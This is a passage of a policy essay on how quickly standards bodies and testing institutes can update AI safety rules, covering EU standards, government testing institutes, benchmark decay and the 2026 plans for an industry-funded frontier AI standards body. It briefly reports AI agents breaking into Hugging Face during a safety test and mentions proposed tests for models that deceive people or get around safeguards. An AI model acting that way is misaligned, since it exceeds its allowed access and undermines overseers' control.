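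In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) estimated how much of this slowdown came from companies fighting over the outcome. For each of 2,601 draft documents, he calculated the commercial share of organisations on the committee's mailing list, which he nicknamed the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He could not simply compare committees that had many companies with those that had few, because companies might be drawn to harder technical problems, which take longer anyway.

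He therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental papers as a control. These often come from the same committees and go through the same procedure, but the IETF does not endorse them as standards. Companies have little reason to delay a paper that nobody has to follow. If commercial participation lengthens only the work on standards, the likely cause is a fight over who benefits from them.

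Each percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the control documents, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 12 days. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies almost eight extra months for a typical standard. Alternative calculations gave between 4 and 12 days per point. The effect was largest for user-facing software, such as messaging, where companies had competing products, and was roughly zero in some other areas.

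Simcoe also found that standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer, relative to the control documents. He attributes this to these authors having less to trade, since they rarely own patents to license or products to change. If he is right, a standards body that adds civil society members to a consensus committee should expect slower decisions unless it also changes the voting rule.

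The time needed for a standard grew by 49 days a year, but the control documents, which had no commercial stakes, also slowed by 31 days a year. More than half of the slowdown therefore came from something other than commercial conflict, such as heavier workloads or more complicated technology.

The study cannot show that the delays were harmful, because a longer argument may produce a better standard, as in Farrell and Simcoe's model. Its findings are about compatibility standards, and a safety committee could be slower if some members would prefer no standard.

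### How the delays add up

These studies measure who gives advice and how long it takes to write, but not the effect of reviewing it more often. That effect can be calculated. Suppose a body starts a review every *R* years, drafting takes *D* years and adoption takes another *A* years. Evidence that arrives just before a review starts hardly waits at all, while evidence that arrives just afterwards waits nearly *R* years. If evidence arrives evenly, the average wait is half the interval, and the average lag from usable evidence to adoption is:

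*R*/2 + *D* + *A*

The table applies this to four invented bodies.

| Review interval | Average wait | Drafting | Adoption | Average lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 3 years | 1 year | 6.5 years |
| 1 year | 0.5 years | 3 years | 1 year | 4.5 years |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year | 1 year | 4.5 years |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 3 months | 1.2 months | 5.7 months |

Cutting a year from drafting or adoption shortens the average lag by a year, while cutting a year from the review interval shortens it by six months. The second and third bodies are equally fast, although the second starts five times as many reviews. If the second body started a review every three months without drafting any faster, it would have 12 drafts in progress.

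ISO usually revises standards every five years and takes 18 to 36 months to develop one. On that timetable, new evidence would take an average of four to five and a half years to reach a published standard, not counting the time governments take to adopt it.

The lag also determines how much of a body's advice is out of date. If new evidence overturns four out of 100 recommendations a year, with no repeats, a body with an average lag of 6.5 years will have about 26 outdated recommendations at any time, compared with about two for a body with a lag of 5.7 months.

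Even the quarterly body would struggle to keep up if AI changed fast enough. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months. A rule based on tests of the best current models would take effect 5.7 months later, when new models could handle tasks 2.7 times as long. With a doubling time of seven months, the tasks would be 1.8 times as long. A model that can complete longer tasks is not proportionally more dangerous, but this growth is a reason to write rules that tighten automatically when a model passes a given test.

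### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that reviewers notice the relevant evidence and act on it at every review. The radiation commission looked at new data every year but still took three years to respond to the bomb-survivor studies, so a shorter official interval might have changed nothing. Drafting time may also depend on the interval. If committee members know the next review is five years away, they have more reason to fight over the current text, so more frequent reviews could be less contentious.

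The formula measures the interval from the start of one review to the start of the next. If the first body in the table instead waited five years after publishing a recommendation before starting the next review, its full cycle would last eight years and its average lag would rise from 6.5 to 8 years.

Evidence may also arrive unevenly. If incidents double every year, most of the evidence in a five-year cycle appears near the end, and the average wait for review falls from 2.5 years to about 1.3. This shorter average is not very reassuring, because the earliest warnings still go unreviewed for almost five years while incidents become more frequent.

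An event trigger can save more time than a shorter cycle. Suppose the first body keeps its five-year cycle but can also start work within a month of an accident and draft an amendment in six months through a faster procedure. Adoption still takes a year, so the average lag for these cases is 19 months, compared with 4.5 years for the body that reviews everything annually.

The trigger helps only with harms that set it off. In this example, the five-year body is faster on average than the annual one if at least 41% of harms do so. Much of the advantage comes from faster drafting. If an amendment still took three years to write, 83% of harms would have to set off the trigger.

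Fires and air crashes would easily pass that test, but slow harms such as cancer from a workplace chemical might not. A body can widen the trigger to include near misses, failed safety tests and unusual patterns in incident reports, as long as someone is required to report them. A wider trigger will produce more false alarms, which is a reason to let emergency amendments expire, as they do in the fire code.

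## AI standards and testing bodies already at work

AI already has standards committees, government testing institutes and scientific panels. Their records show how long each body took to produce its first results and who could have stopped it, but not how often these bodies reopen their advice, because most are too young to have revised anything.

### A standard for managing AI

The main international committee on AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and the IEC created in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, which send delegations of experts. Many of the experts work for technology companies, which usually pay for their time. A working group writes a draft, the committee comments on it, and the national bodies vote on a near-final text.

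The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must write a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, decide how to deal with those risks and effects, and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

The standard sets no limit on acceptable risk, because each organisation chooses its own criteria. It specifies no test for whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and no result that would block a release. Two developers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one withheld a dangerous model and the other released it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification. This is evidence that an auditor found a working management process, but it is weak evidence that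 a particular model is safe.

A standard like this can stay usable through a five-year review cycle because good management practices change slowly and because it leaves the fastest-changing questions to the company.

The EU decided that it needed a standard other than ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. According to *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), from Britain's national standards body, BSI, one gap is that the international standard has no equivalent of the legal compliance strategy that the Act requires.

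### Two missed deadlines in Europe

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, Europe's general and electrotechnical standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21, a joint committee the two organisations created in 2021, drafts the standards.

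The committee missed its first deadline, April 2025, and a revised one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in June 2026. The Commission's reference to it in the EU's Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month.

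EN 18286 took almost 41 months from request to citation. That is less than the European average of 73 months that CEN-CENELEC reported for 2024, but more than the 23 months the Commission had allowed for the whole set of standards. The Commission made its request before legislators finished the AI Act, so the committee had the final text, published in July 2024, for only nine months before its first deadline. However, the comparison with the European average makes the committee look faster than it is, because its slowest standards are not finished.

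Smith also blamed the delay in finishing the first standard on limited resources, requirements that no international standard covered, and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes shortcuts the two bodies took in October 2025. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well, in which case comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

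The shortcuts make sense if the second version follows quickly. CEN and CENELEC promised to start preparing it immediately after publishing the first, but nothing forces them to finish it. A European standard with known faults can stay in use until somebody replaces it, whereas an emergency amendment to an American fire code lapses unless the full committee confirms it.

The Commission has since proposed changing the whole system to cut the average development time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The plan sets clearer deadlines and specifies when the Commission can use its own "common specifications" if standards are not ready. Even at the new average, a request made in May 2023 would not produce a standard until May 2027.

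### Did the late standards postpone the law?

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament briefing cites late standards as one reason for the delay. The amendment was also meant to address problems in setting up national authorities.

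The postponement was avoidable even though the standards were late. Companies could have shown their compliance in other ways, though at greater cost and with less certainty, and legislators could have kept the dates and delayed only the penalties. Many companies wanted more time anyway. The missing standards probably made the delay much easier to defend, but nobody can say whether legislators would have refused it if the standards had been ready.

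The Commission's original proposal would have started the duties only after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the later dates as a backstop. That would have given a company that wanted to avoid the duties a reason to stall the committee. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so a company now gains much less by stalling.

### Who writes Europe's standards

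Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to the committee's standard EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

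When the campaigners asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations, it replied that it held no documents showing them. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it oversees the work in other ways. Seven of its officials have registered as non-voting observers, the standards organisations must report every six months, and the Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft.

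These checks can catch a standard that falls short of the law. They are less useful for spotting influence when a weaker and a stronger requirement might both be legal. Publishing each expert's employer and clients would help outsiders notice such influence and would hardly slow the drafting. In April the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked to meet officials to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness. Seven months later she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

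The Commission funds part of the work through grants to CEN and CENELEC. A separate EU programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts on computing and communications standards, but the average of less than €8,000 per expert would not support someone competing with a company's full-time staff.

### A code written in nine months

The EU used a different procedure for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting of a code of practice. About a thousand people and organisations took part. The work began on 30 September 2024, went through three public drafts, and ended on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

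The experts were faster mainly because they could hear objections and then decide for themselves what to write. A company could argue against a measure but had no vote to block it. The experts could also borrow from safety policies developers had already published, so their task may have been easier than JTC 21's.

Companies still had some power because signing the code was voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing brings a smaller legal benefit than following a European standard, since only standards can create a presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

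The AI Office is supposed to review the code at least every two years and can clarify the text between reviews. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, analyses the rules on who inside a company is responsible for severe risks. It explains how to divide the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and includes a checklist. Issuing guidance like this is quicker than revising the code, but guidance cannot add a duty that the experts left out.

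### Testing with the developer's permission

Governments have also set up institutes to test models. The US government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to oppose foreign rules that burden American companies.

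The secretary did not need a vote in Congress to do this. An institute with its own statute, a protected budget and a fixed-term director would have been harder to redirect. Funding has also been modest. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the original institute in 2024, about 1% of FINRA's regulatory fees in 2025.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could run them on its own servers without the company's permission. It can test an unreleased or closed American model only if the developer agrees. CAISI is therefore freest to criticise the foreign models that its government most wants criticised. That does not make the DeepSeek findings wrong, but the results CAISI publishes are probably a skewed sample.

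Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money, with a reported annual budget of about £66 million, but it too depends on developers' consent. Developers promised pre-release access at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but journalists reported the following April that most had not yet provided it. When the institute published results for five models that May, it identified them only by colours. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published results from joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, both of which they named.

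Publishing named results is better because customers and regulators can act on them. But a developer that dislikes a finding can offer less access next time, and the institute has no legal power to require more. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a result to keep its access. A larger budget would not remove this risk, because it comes from the terms of access.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, access the models to run its own evaluations and impose fines. It began enforcing the rules in August 2026 with the support of a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Its powers are too new to judge, but they show that a government can test models without relying on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

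### The companies' existing forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Member companies fund and govern it. Its staff publish reports on practices such as testing for dangerous capabilities. In March 2025, the Forum announced that members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

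This could shorten the delay in detection, the first in the chain, because one developer can warn the others before a problem spreads. Nuclear operators share similar warnings through INPO, but the Forum lacks INPO's inspections, compulsory recommendations and link to insurance. A company that left the Forum would lose information and perhaps some reputation. Outsiders also cannot see how much members share. Three of the founders are planning a standards authority that would have a wider role.

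### Scientific panels on a yearly cycle

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on advanced AI without recommending policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads about 100 experts, and the British government funds the secretariat. About 30 countries nominated advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish.

The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team concluded that a year was too long to wait, so it published shorter updates on new capabilities and their risks in October 2025 and on safeguards in November 2025. Updating one topic at a time avoids the radiation commission's problem of letting the slowest subject hold up the others.

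The United Nations created its own panel in August 2025. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 despite American opposition. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and are supposed to report every year, starting in time for a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has wider political backing than Bengio's group, but a government that voted against it can easily ignore it.

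Both panels are much faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which publishes full assessments every five to eight years and special reports in between. Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, which takes time and can weaken the wording but makes the findings hard for them to disown later. Slow cycles do less damage in climate science, where a few more years of data usually refine earlier findings. A review of AI that omitted the last five years would leave out almost everything about current models.

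The table compares the bodies, with the IPCC included for reference.

| Body | Funder | Members | Cycle | Recent output | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SC 42 | National standards bodies, sales and experts' employers | National delegations | Usually five years | ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 | 18 to 36 months is typical |
| JTC 21 | National bodies, experts' employers and EU grants | Experts from national bodies | Second versions to follow the first | EN 18286, cited October 2026 | 41 months from request |
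| EU code of practice | EU | 13 lead experts, about 1,000 participants | At least every two years | Code, July 2025 | Nine months |
| CAISI | US government | Government staff | None fixed | DeepSeek evaluation, September 2025 | About six weeks after the newest model's release |
| AI Security Institute | UK government | Government staff | None fixed | Advice on technical best practice, 2026 | Varies |
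| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Frontier developers | None fixed | Information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | 20 months from founding |
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly UK government | About 100 experts | Yearly, with updates | Second report, February 2026 | 13 months after the first |
| UN panel | United Nations | 40 experts | Yearly | First report due July 2026 | 11 months from creation |
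| IPCC | Governments | 195 governments, volunteer authors | Five to eight years | Synthesis report, March 2023 | Over eight years after the previous one |

Decision rules seem to affect speed more than the source of funding, which does not explain the differences because governments fund both CAISI and the IPCC. Small groups with the final say wrote the code and the International AI Safety Report in about a year or less each, while bodies that need many countries to agree took much longer. Part of the gap exists because some tasks are harder, particularly the IPCC's.

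### A benchmark that lasted 18 months

All of these bodies need ways to measure what models can do, but a good measure can stop working within a couple of years. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks).

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023, with each task taken from a real problem in one of 12 open-source software projects. A model received the problem description and the code, then wrote a repair that had to pass hidden tests. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers checking each one. In August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, and developers across the industry adopted it.

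By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

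That percentage amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score about 84%, so the best models could barely raise their scores any further by fair means.

Some models had also been trained on the answers, because the tasks and their solutions were public and developers train models on large amounts of public code. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for about six percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, as much as the best score had risen in six months.

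Unfair tests make a model look less capable than it is, while memorised answers have the opposite effect. Correcting a score requires knowing the size of both errors. In a test for dangerous capabilities, underestimating the model is worse, because a developer could then release a model that is more dangerous than its score suggests.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

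OpenAI was not a neutral judge, since it had created SWE-bench Verified and sold models ranked on it. Its audit also covered only tasks that o3 had struggled with, where faults were most likely, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the full set. But OpenAI published examples that others can check, and the research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

If an ISO committee had begun writing a standard around SWE-bench Verified on the day the benchmark was released, the standard would have come out in February 2026 at the earliest, just as OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. A standard would be less likely to go out of date if it required developers to test programming ability on tasks the model has not seen. A small technical group could keep a separate list of approved tests, each with an expiry date, and update the list within weeks.

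Keeping the tasks secret would slow contamination, but it would also make faults harder to find, because outside engineers could not read the tests. The body would have to let independent reviewers inspect them in private, and it could not let the developers whose models it tests choose the reviewers.

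## The 2026 plans for an industry-funded frontier AI standards body

A group that keeps replacing outdated tests needs skilled staff, powerful computers and early access to models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that AI developers fund such a group. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

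Others had already made similar proposals. Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation in April and that Google published its own version in June.

That same month, the US government put two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls within days of their launch. Anthropic had to disable both worldwide and spent about two weeks negotiating their return. According to Anthropic's account in TechCentral, there were no rules or protocol to guide the talks. OpenAI then agreed to offer its next model, at least at first, only to partners the government had vetted. Developers therefore had a commercial reason to want a predictable procedure, whatever they thought about safety.

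### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, proposes that the United States create a standards body modelled on FINRA, under federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the money. Hassabis says the funding must be enough to attract leading researchers and pay for large-scale testing, but he does not say how developers would split the cost or whether one could refuse to pay.

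The body would choose benchmarks and a threshold score. Any model that reached the threshold would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether the public could download it. Its developer would voluntarily share it for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether the model could assist cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. It would update the tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start".

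At first the body would develop its tests in consultation with developers. Later it would write held-out tests, which developers cannot see and so cannot train their models to pass. Once the testing proved effective, a model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the US market. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

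Quarterly updates look frequent enough, given that SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months. The review period of at most 30 days is less convincing, because a developer could share a model the day before release and still follow the plan. Even a full 30 days would be tight, since CAISI took about six weeks to publish its DeepSeek evaluation.

Some harm also occurs before release. During a safety test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. A review in the last month before release could easily come too late to prevent an accident like that.

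A less obvious flaw in the moving threshold is that it can exempt models that are still dangerous. Suppose the best models score 85 on the benchmarks and the threshold is 80. A year later the best models score 95, and the body raises the threshold to 90. A new model that scores 85 would now escape review, although it is as capable as the models the body tested a year earlier. Exempting it makes sense if defences have improved. But if a model that scores 85 can still help someone make a weapon, the body should keep testing every new model that reaches that score.

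### Would independent members have a majority?

According to several press accounts, independent members would have a majority on the board. In his essay, Hassabis promises only a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives. That description would also fit a board on which they were a minority, such as a 15-member board with two of each.

The stronger claim seems to come from an interview-based Axios article, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, published the same day as the essay. Axios reported that Hassabis envisioned a "majority-independent board" that would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The quoted phrase is the reporter's wording, not Hassabis's. TechCentral then repeated it.

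Nothing Hassabis has published commits the body to an independent majority, though he may well want one. He also hasn't defined independence, and a loose definition might include a professor whose laboratory relies on a developer's computers. The essay doesn't specify who would appoint the members or who could dismiss them.

### From a White House plan to a private one

The proposal won quick support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block a release from the start.

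Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg report, the plan would have let Wall Street firms help set the safety standards. This was useful because banks lose money when a model helps someone hack them. It was unclear how the body would be funded, what tests it would require and what the SEC would do.

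The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a self-regulatory organisation for futures traders, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises a similar body that writes reliability rules for the electricity grid. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) therefore overstates the SEC's position when it describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Congress could instead choose a supervisor that knows more about technology than the SEC does.

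The White House plan stalled after officials had drafted an executive order. 李 writes that progress stopped after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, while Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts may be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

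On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later The Information reported its provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). SAFA would support outside tests, certify auditors, and specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. The last task could be valuable because vague promises are hard to audit.

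The planners had discussed possible leaders from both political parties, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). But 李 cautions that the planners had not contacted everyone on the list.

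Two possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find experts without ties to developers. Beth Barnes founded METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models. Paul Christiano advises CAISI but also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Most conflict-of-interest rules would bar him from decisions about OpenAI, though he may be an excellent adviser.

SAFA had apparently not launched by early December. At a Dublin conference in mid-October, Hassabis was still arguing for a standards body, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026).

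### Six companies choose their own auditors

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories include the two companies whose chief executives had opposed the earlier plan. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. That probably made it easier for them to sign.

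Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models and tries to stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks whether those controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

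According to CNA, the White House and the companies set dates for some of these steps at a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees meet by then.

The accord does not create a common auditor or testing method, so each company can look for the most lenient auditor that customers and officials will still believe, as Lerner and Tirole's theory predicts. Until the companies agree on demanding common standards, an auditor may only be able to check whether a company follows its own rules. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation.

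The six companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which overlaps with SAFA's main job. If both groups do this, a developer could follow whichever standards are easier.

The Paris declaration followed in November. Its signatories promised to follow common technical standards and disclose their models' capabilities and risks. The companies also agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatory governments were Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to BetaKit. OpenAI and Anthropic signed but Google did not, so the companies planning SAFA have not all made the same public commitments.

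### Why let developers pay?

Supporters mainly argue for the body on grounds of speed. Hassabis said in Dublin that ordinary regulation would struggle to keep up with the technology, and Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes the same point about federal rulemaking. OSHA's record supports this argument. But the EU's code of practice shows that a public authority can also move quickly if it lets a small group of experts decide, and that companies need not control that group.

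The argument about money and expertise is stronger. Testing a frontier model takes expensive computers and people whom developers also want to hire. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders doubt CAISI has enough technical skill or funding. These insiders have an interest in saying so, but CAISI has had far less money than its British counterpart. Developers can afford to fill that gap. Their money would do the most good if they could not withdraw it after an unwelcome result.

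A common body could also help with what Lawfare calls the collective action problem at the heart of AI risk. Suppose each of three developers wants to spend another month testing its model but expects to lose customers if its competitors release theirs first. All three may skip the extra month, even though each would prefer a rule that made everyone wait. Such a rule works only if it covers every serious competitor. SAFA's first round of assessments is not expected to include Meta or many open-source developers, so its members would still worry about being overtaken.

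*Governing AI Without Agencies* offers a more practical defence. It argues that self-regulatory organisations will do much of the near-term work of governing AI because US courts have limited what agencies can do, AI policy changes with each president and states are passing a patchwork of laws. If that prediction is right, the realistic alternative to SAFA may be no common standard.

### Who gains, and who gets no say

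Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks voluntary standards are too weak. He argues that comparable international bodies, such as the committee that sets banking standards, worked because breaking the rules had real consequences. He also says a process limited to the companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something". SAFA's enforcement powers are still undisclosed, so his first criticism may not apply to the final design.

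Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, went further in September, accusing the dominant American companies of using safety to form a "cartel", The Straits Times reports. He questioned who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, but did not object to rules themselves. Cohere later signed the Paris declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gomez's worry is reasonable, although he runs a competitor and has his own reasons to complain. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complicated review would require. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would protect most start-ups, but not one about to catch up with the leaders. The founders could reduce this danger by giving smaller developers votes on the threshold and charging fees in proportion to revenue.

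Other critics fear that private standards will replace public law. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal legislation would write several states' AI safety laws into federal law and then prevent states from passing their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress barred states from passing their own laws and left the details to an industry body, voters in California or New York would lose a way to correct that body's mistakes.

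SAFA could also give the government an excuse to delay regulating, especially since the White House asked the companies to agree first. But private oversight does not always displace regulation. INPO has worked alongside the nuclear regulator for more than four decades, and OpenAI's head of global affairs has asked the US government to set up a regulatory body.

Foreign governments have other objections. The board in Hassabis's plan would give no seats to countries that use frontier models but do not build them. Lawfare notes that allies may be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as an international standard-setter. The body also has no obvious way to make Chinese developers submit their models. Once people have downloaded a model, denying access to the US market will not remove their copies.

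### A private body's legal problem

SAFA might need government oversight for legal reasons, even if its founders would rather avoid it. Cato Institute (2026) points out that self-regulatory organisations can investigate members, punish them and exclude them from a market. The Alpine ruling has already limited FINRA's power to exclude firms. A purely voluntary SAFA would avoid most of the constitutional problems, mainly because it would have so little power.

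Government oversight also tends to grow. Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975 after self-regulation failed to catch some abuses by brokers. In Cato's phrase, the SEC went "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". An AI body might therefore start as a quick private organisation and gradually become as slow as the agency supervising it. That would weaken the argument about speed, though it might make the body more trustworthy.

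Antitrust law is a more immediate risk. Competitors can usually agree on a common safety test if the process is fair, but they risk liability when they use standards to keep a rival out. In 1980 American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipes in its electrical code. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel company behind much of the campaign was not immune from antitrust liability.

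Coordinating a slowdown would be legally riskier than agreeing on a test, because antitrust law normally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

Public supervision can provide some protection from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the New York Stock Exchange's members to fix their commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to review the rates. If SAFA's founders copied FINRA without a supervisor like the SEC, they would give up a possible antitrust defence and a check on their power. They could ask Congress to exempt safety agreements, but Congress would be wise to require government approval of any slowdown in return.

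### How the plans compare with older industry-funded bodies

The table sets Hassabis's essay beside the press reports about SAFA.

| Feature | Hassabis's essay | SAFA, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Mostly from industry, on unstated terms | Not disclosed |
| Can a developer leave? | Yes at first, but later only by leaving the US market | Not disclosed, though no law would prevent it |
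| Public authority | Federal oversight | None |
| Board | Some independent experts, number not stated | Not disclosed |
| Who runs the tests | The body, with federal agencies | Undecided |
| How often it updates its tests or standards | Perhaps quarterly | Not disclosed |
| Publication of test results | Not stated | Not disclosed |
| Penalty for failing | None at first, later no US release | Not disclosed |

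Hassabis's plan largely meets the condition with the clearest evidence, compulsory membership, but only in its second stage. He gives no date for that stage and does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. A developer that disliked the tests could postpone the second stage by repeatedly finding faults in them. A fixed deadline, with a federal agency ready to impose its own test, would discourage such delays.

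SAFA does worse because no public authority backs it. If its members can leave at will, as investment banks could leave the SEC's voluntary programme, its staff will have to consider whether a strict finding might drive a developer away.

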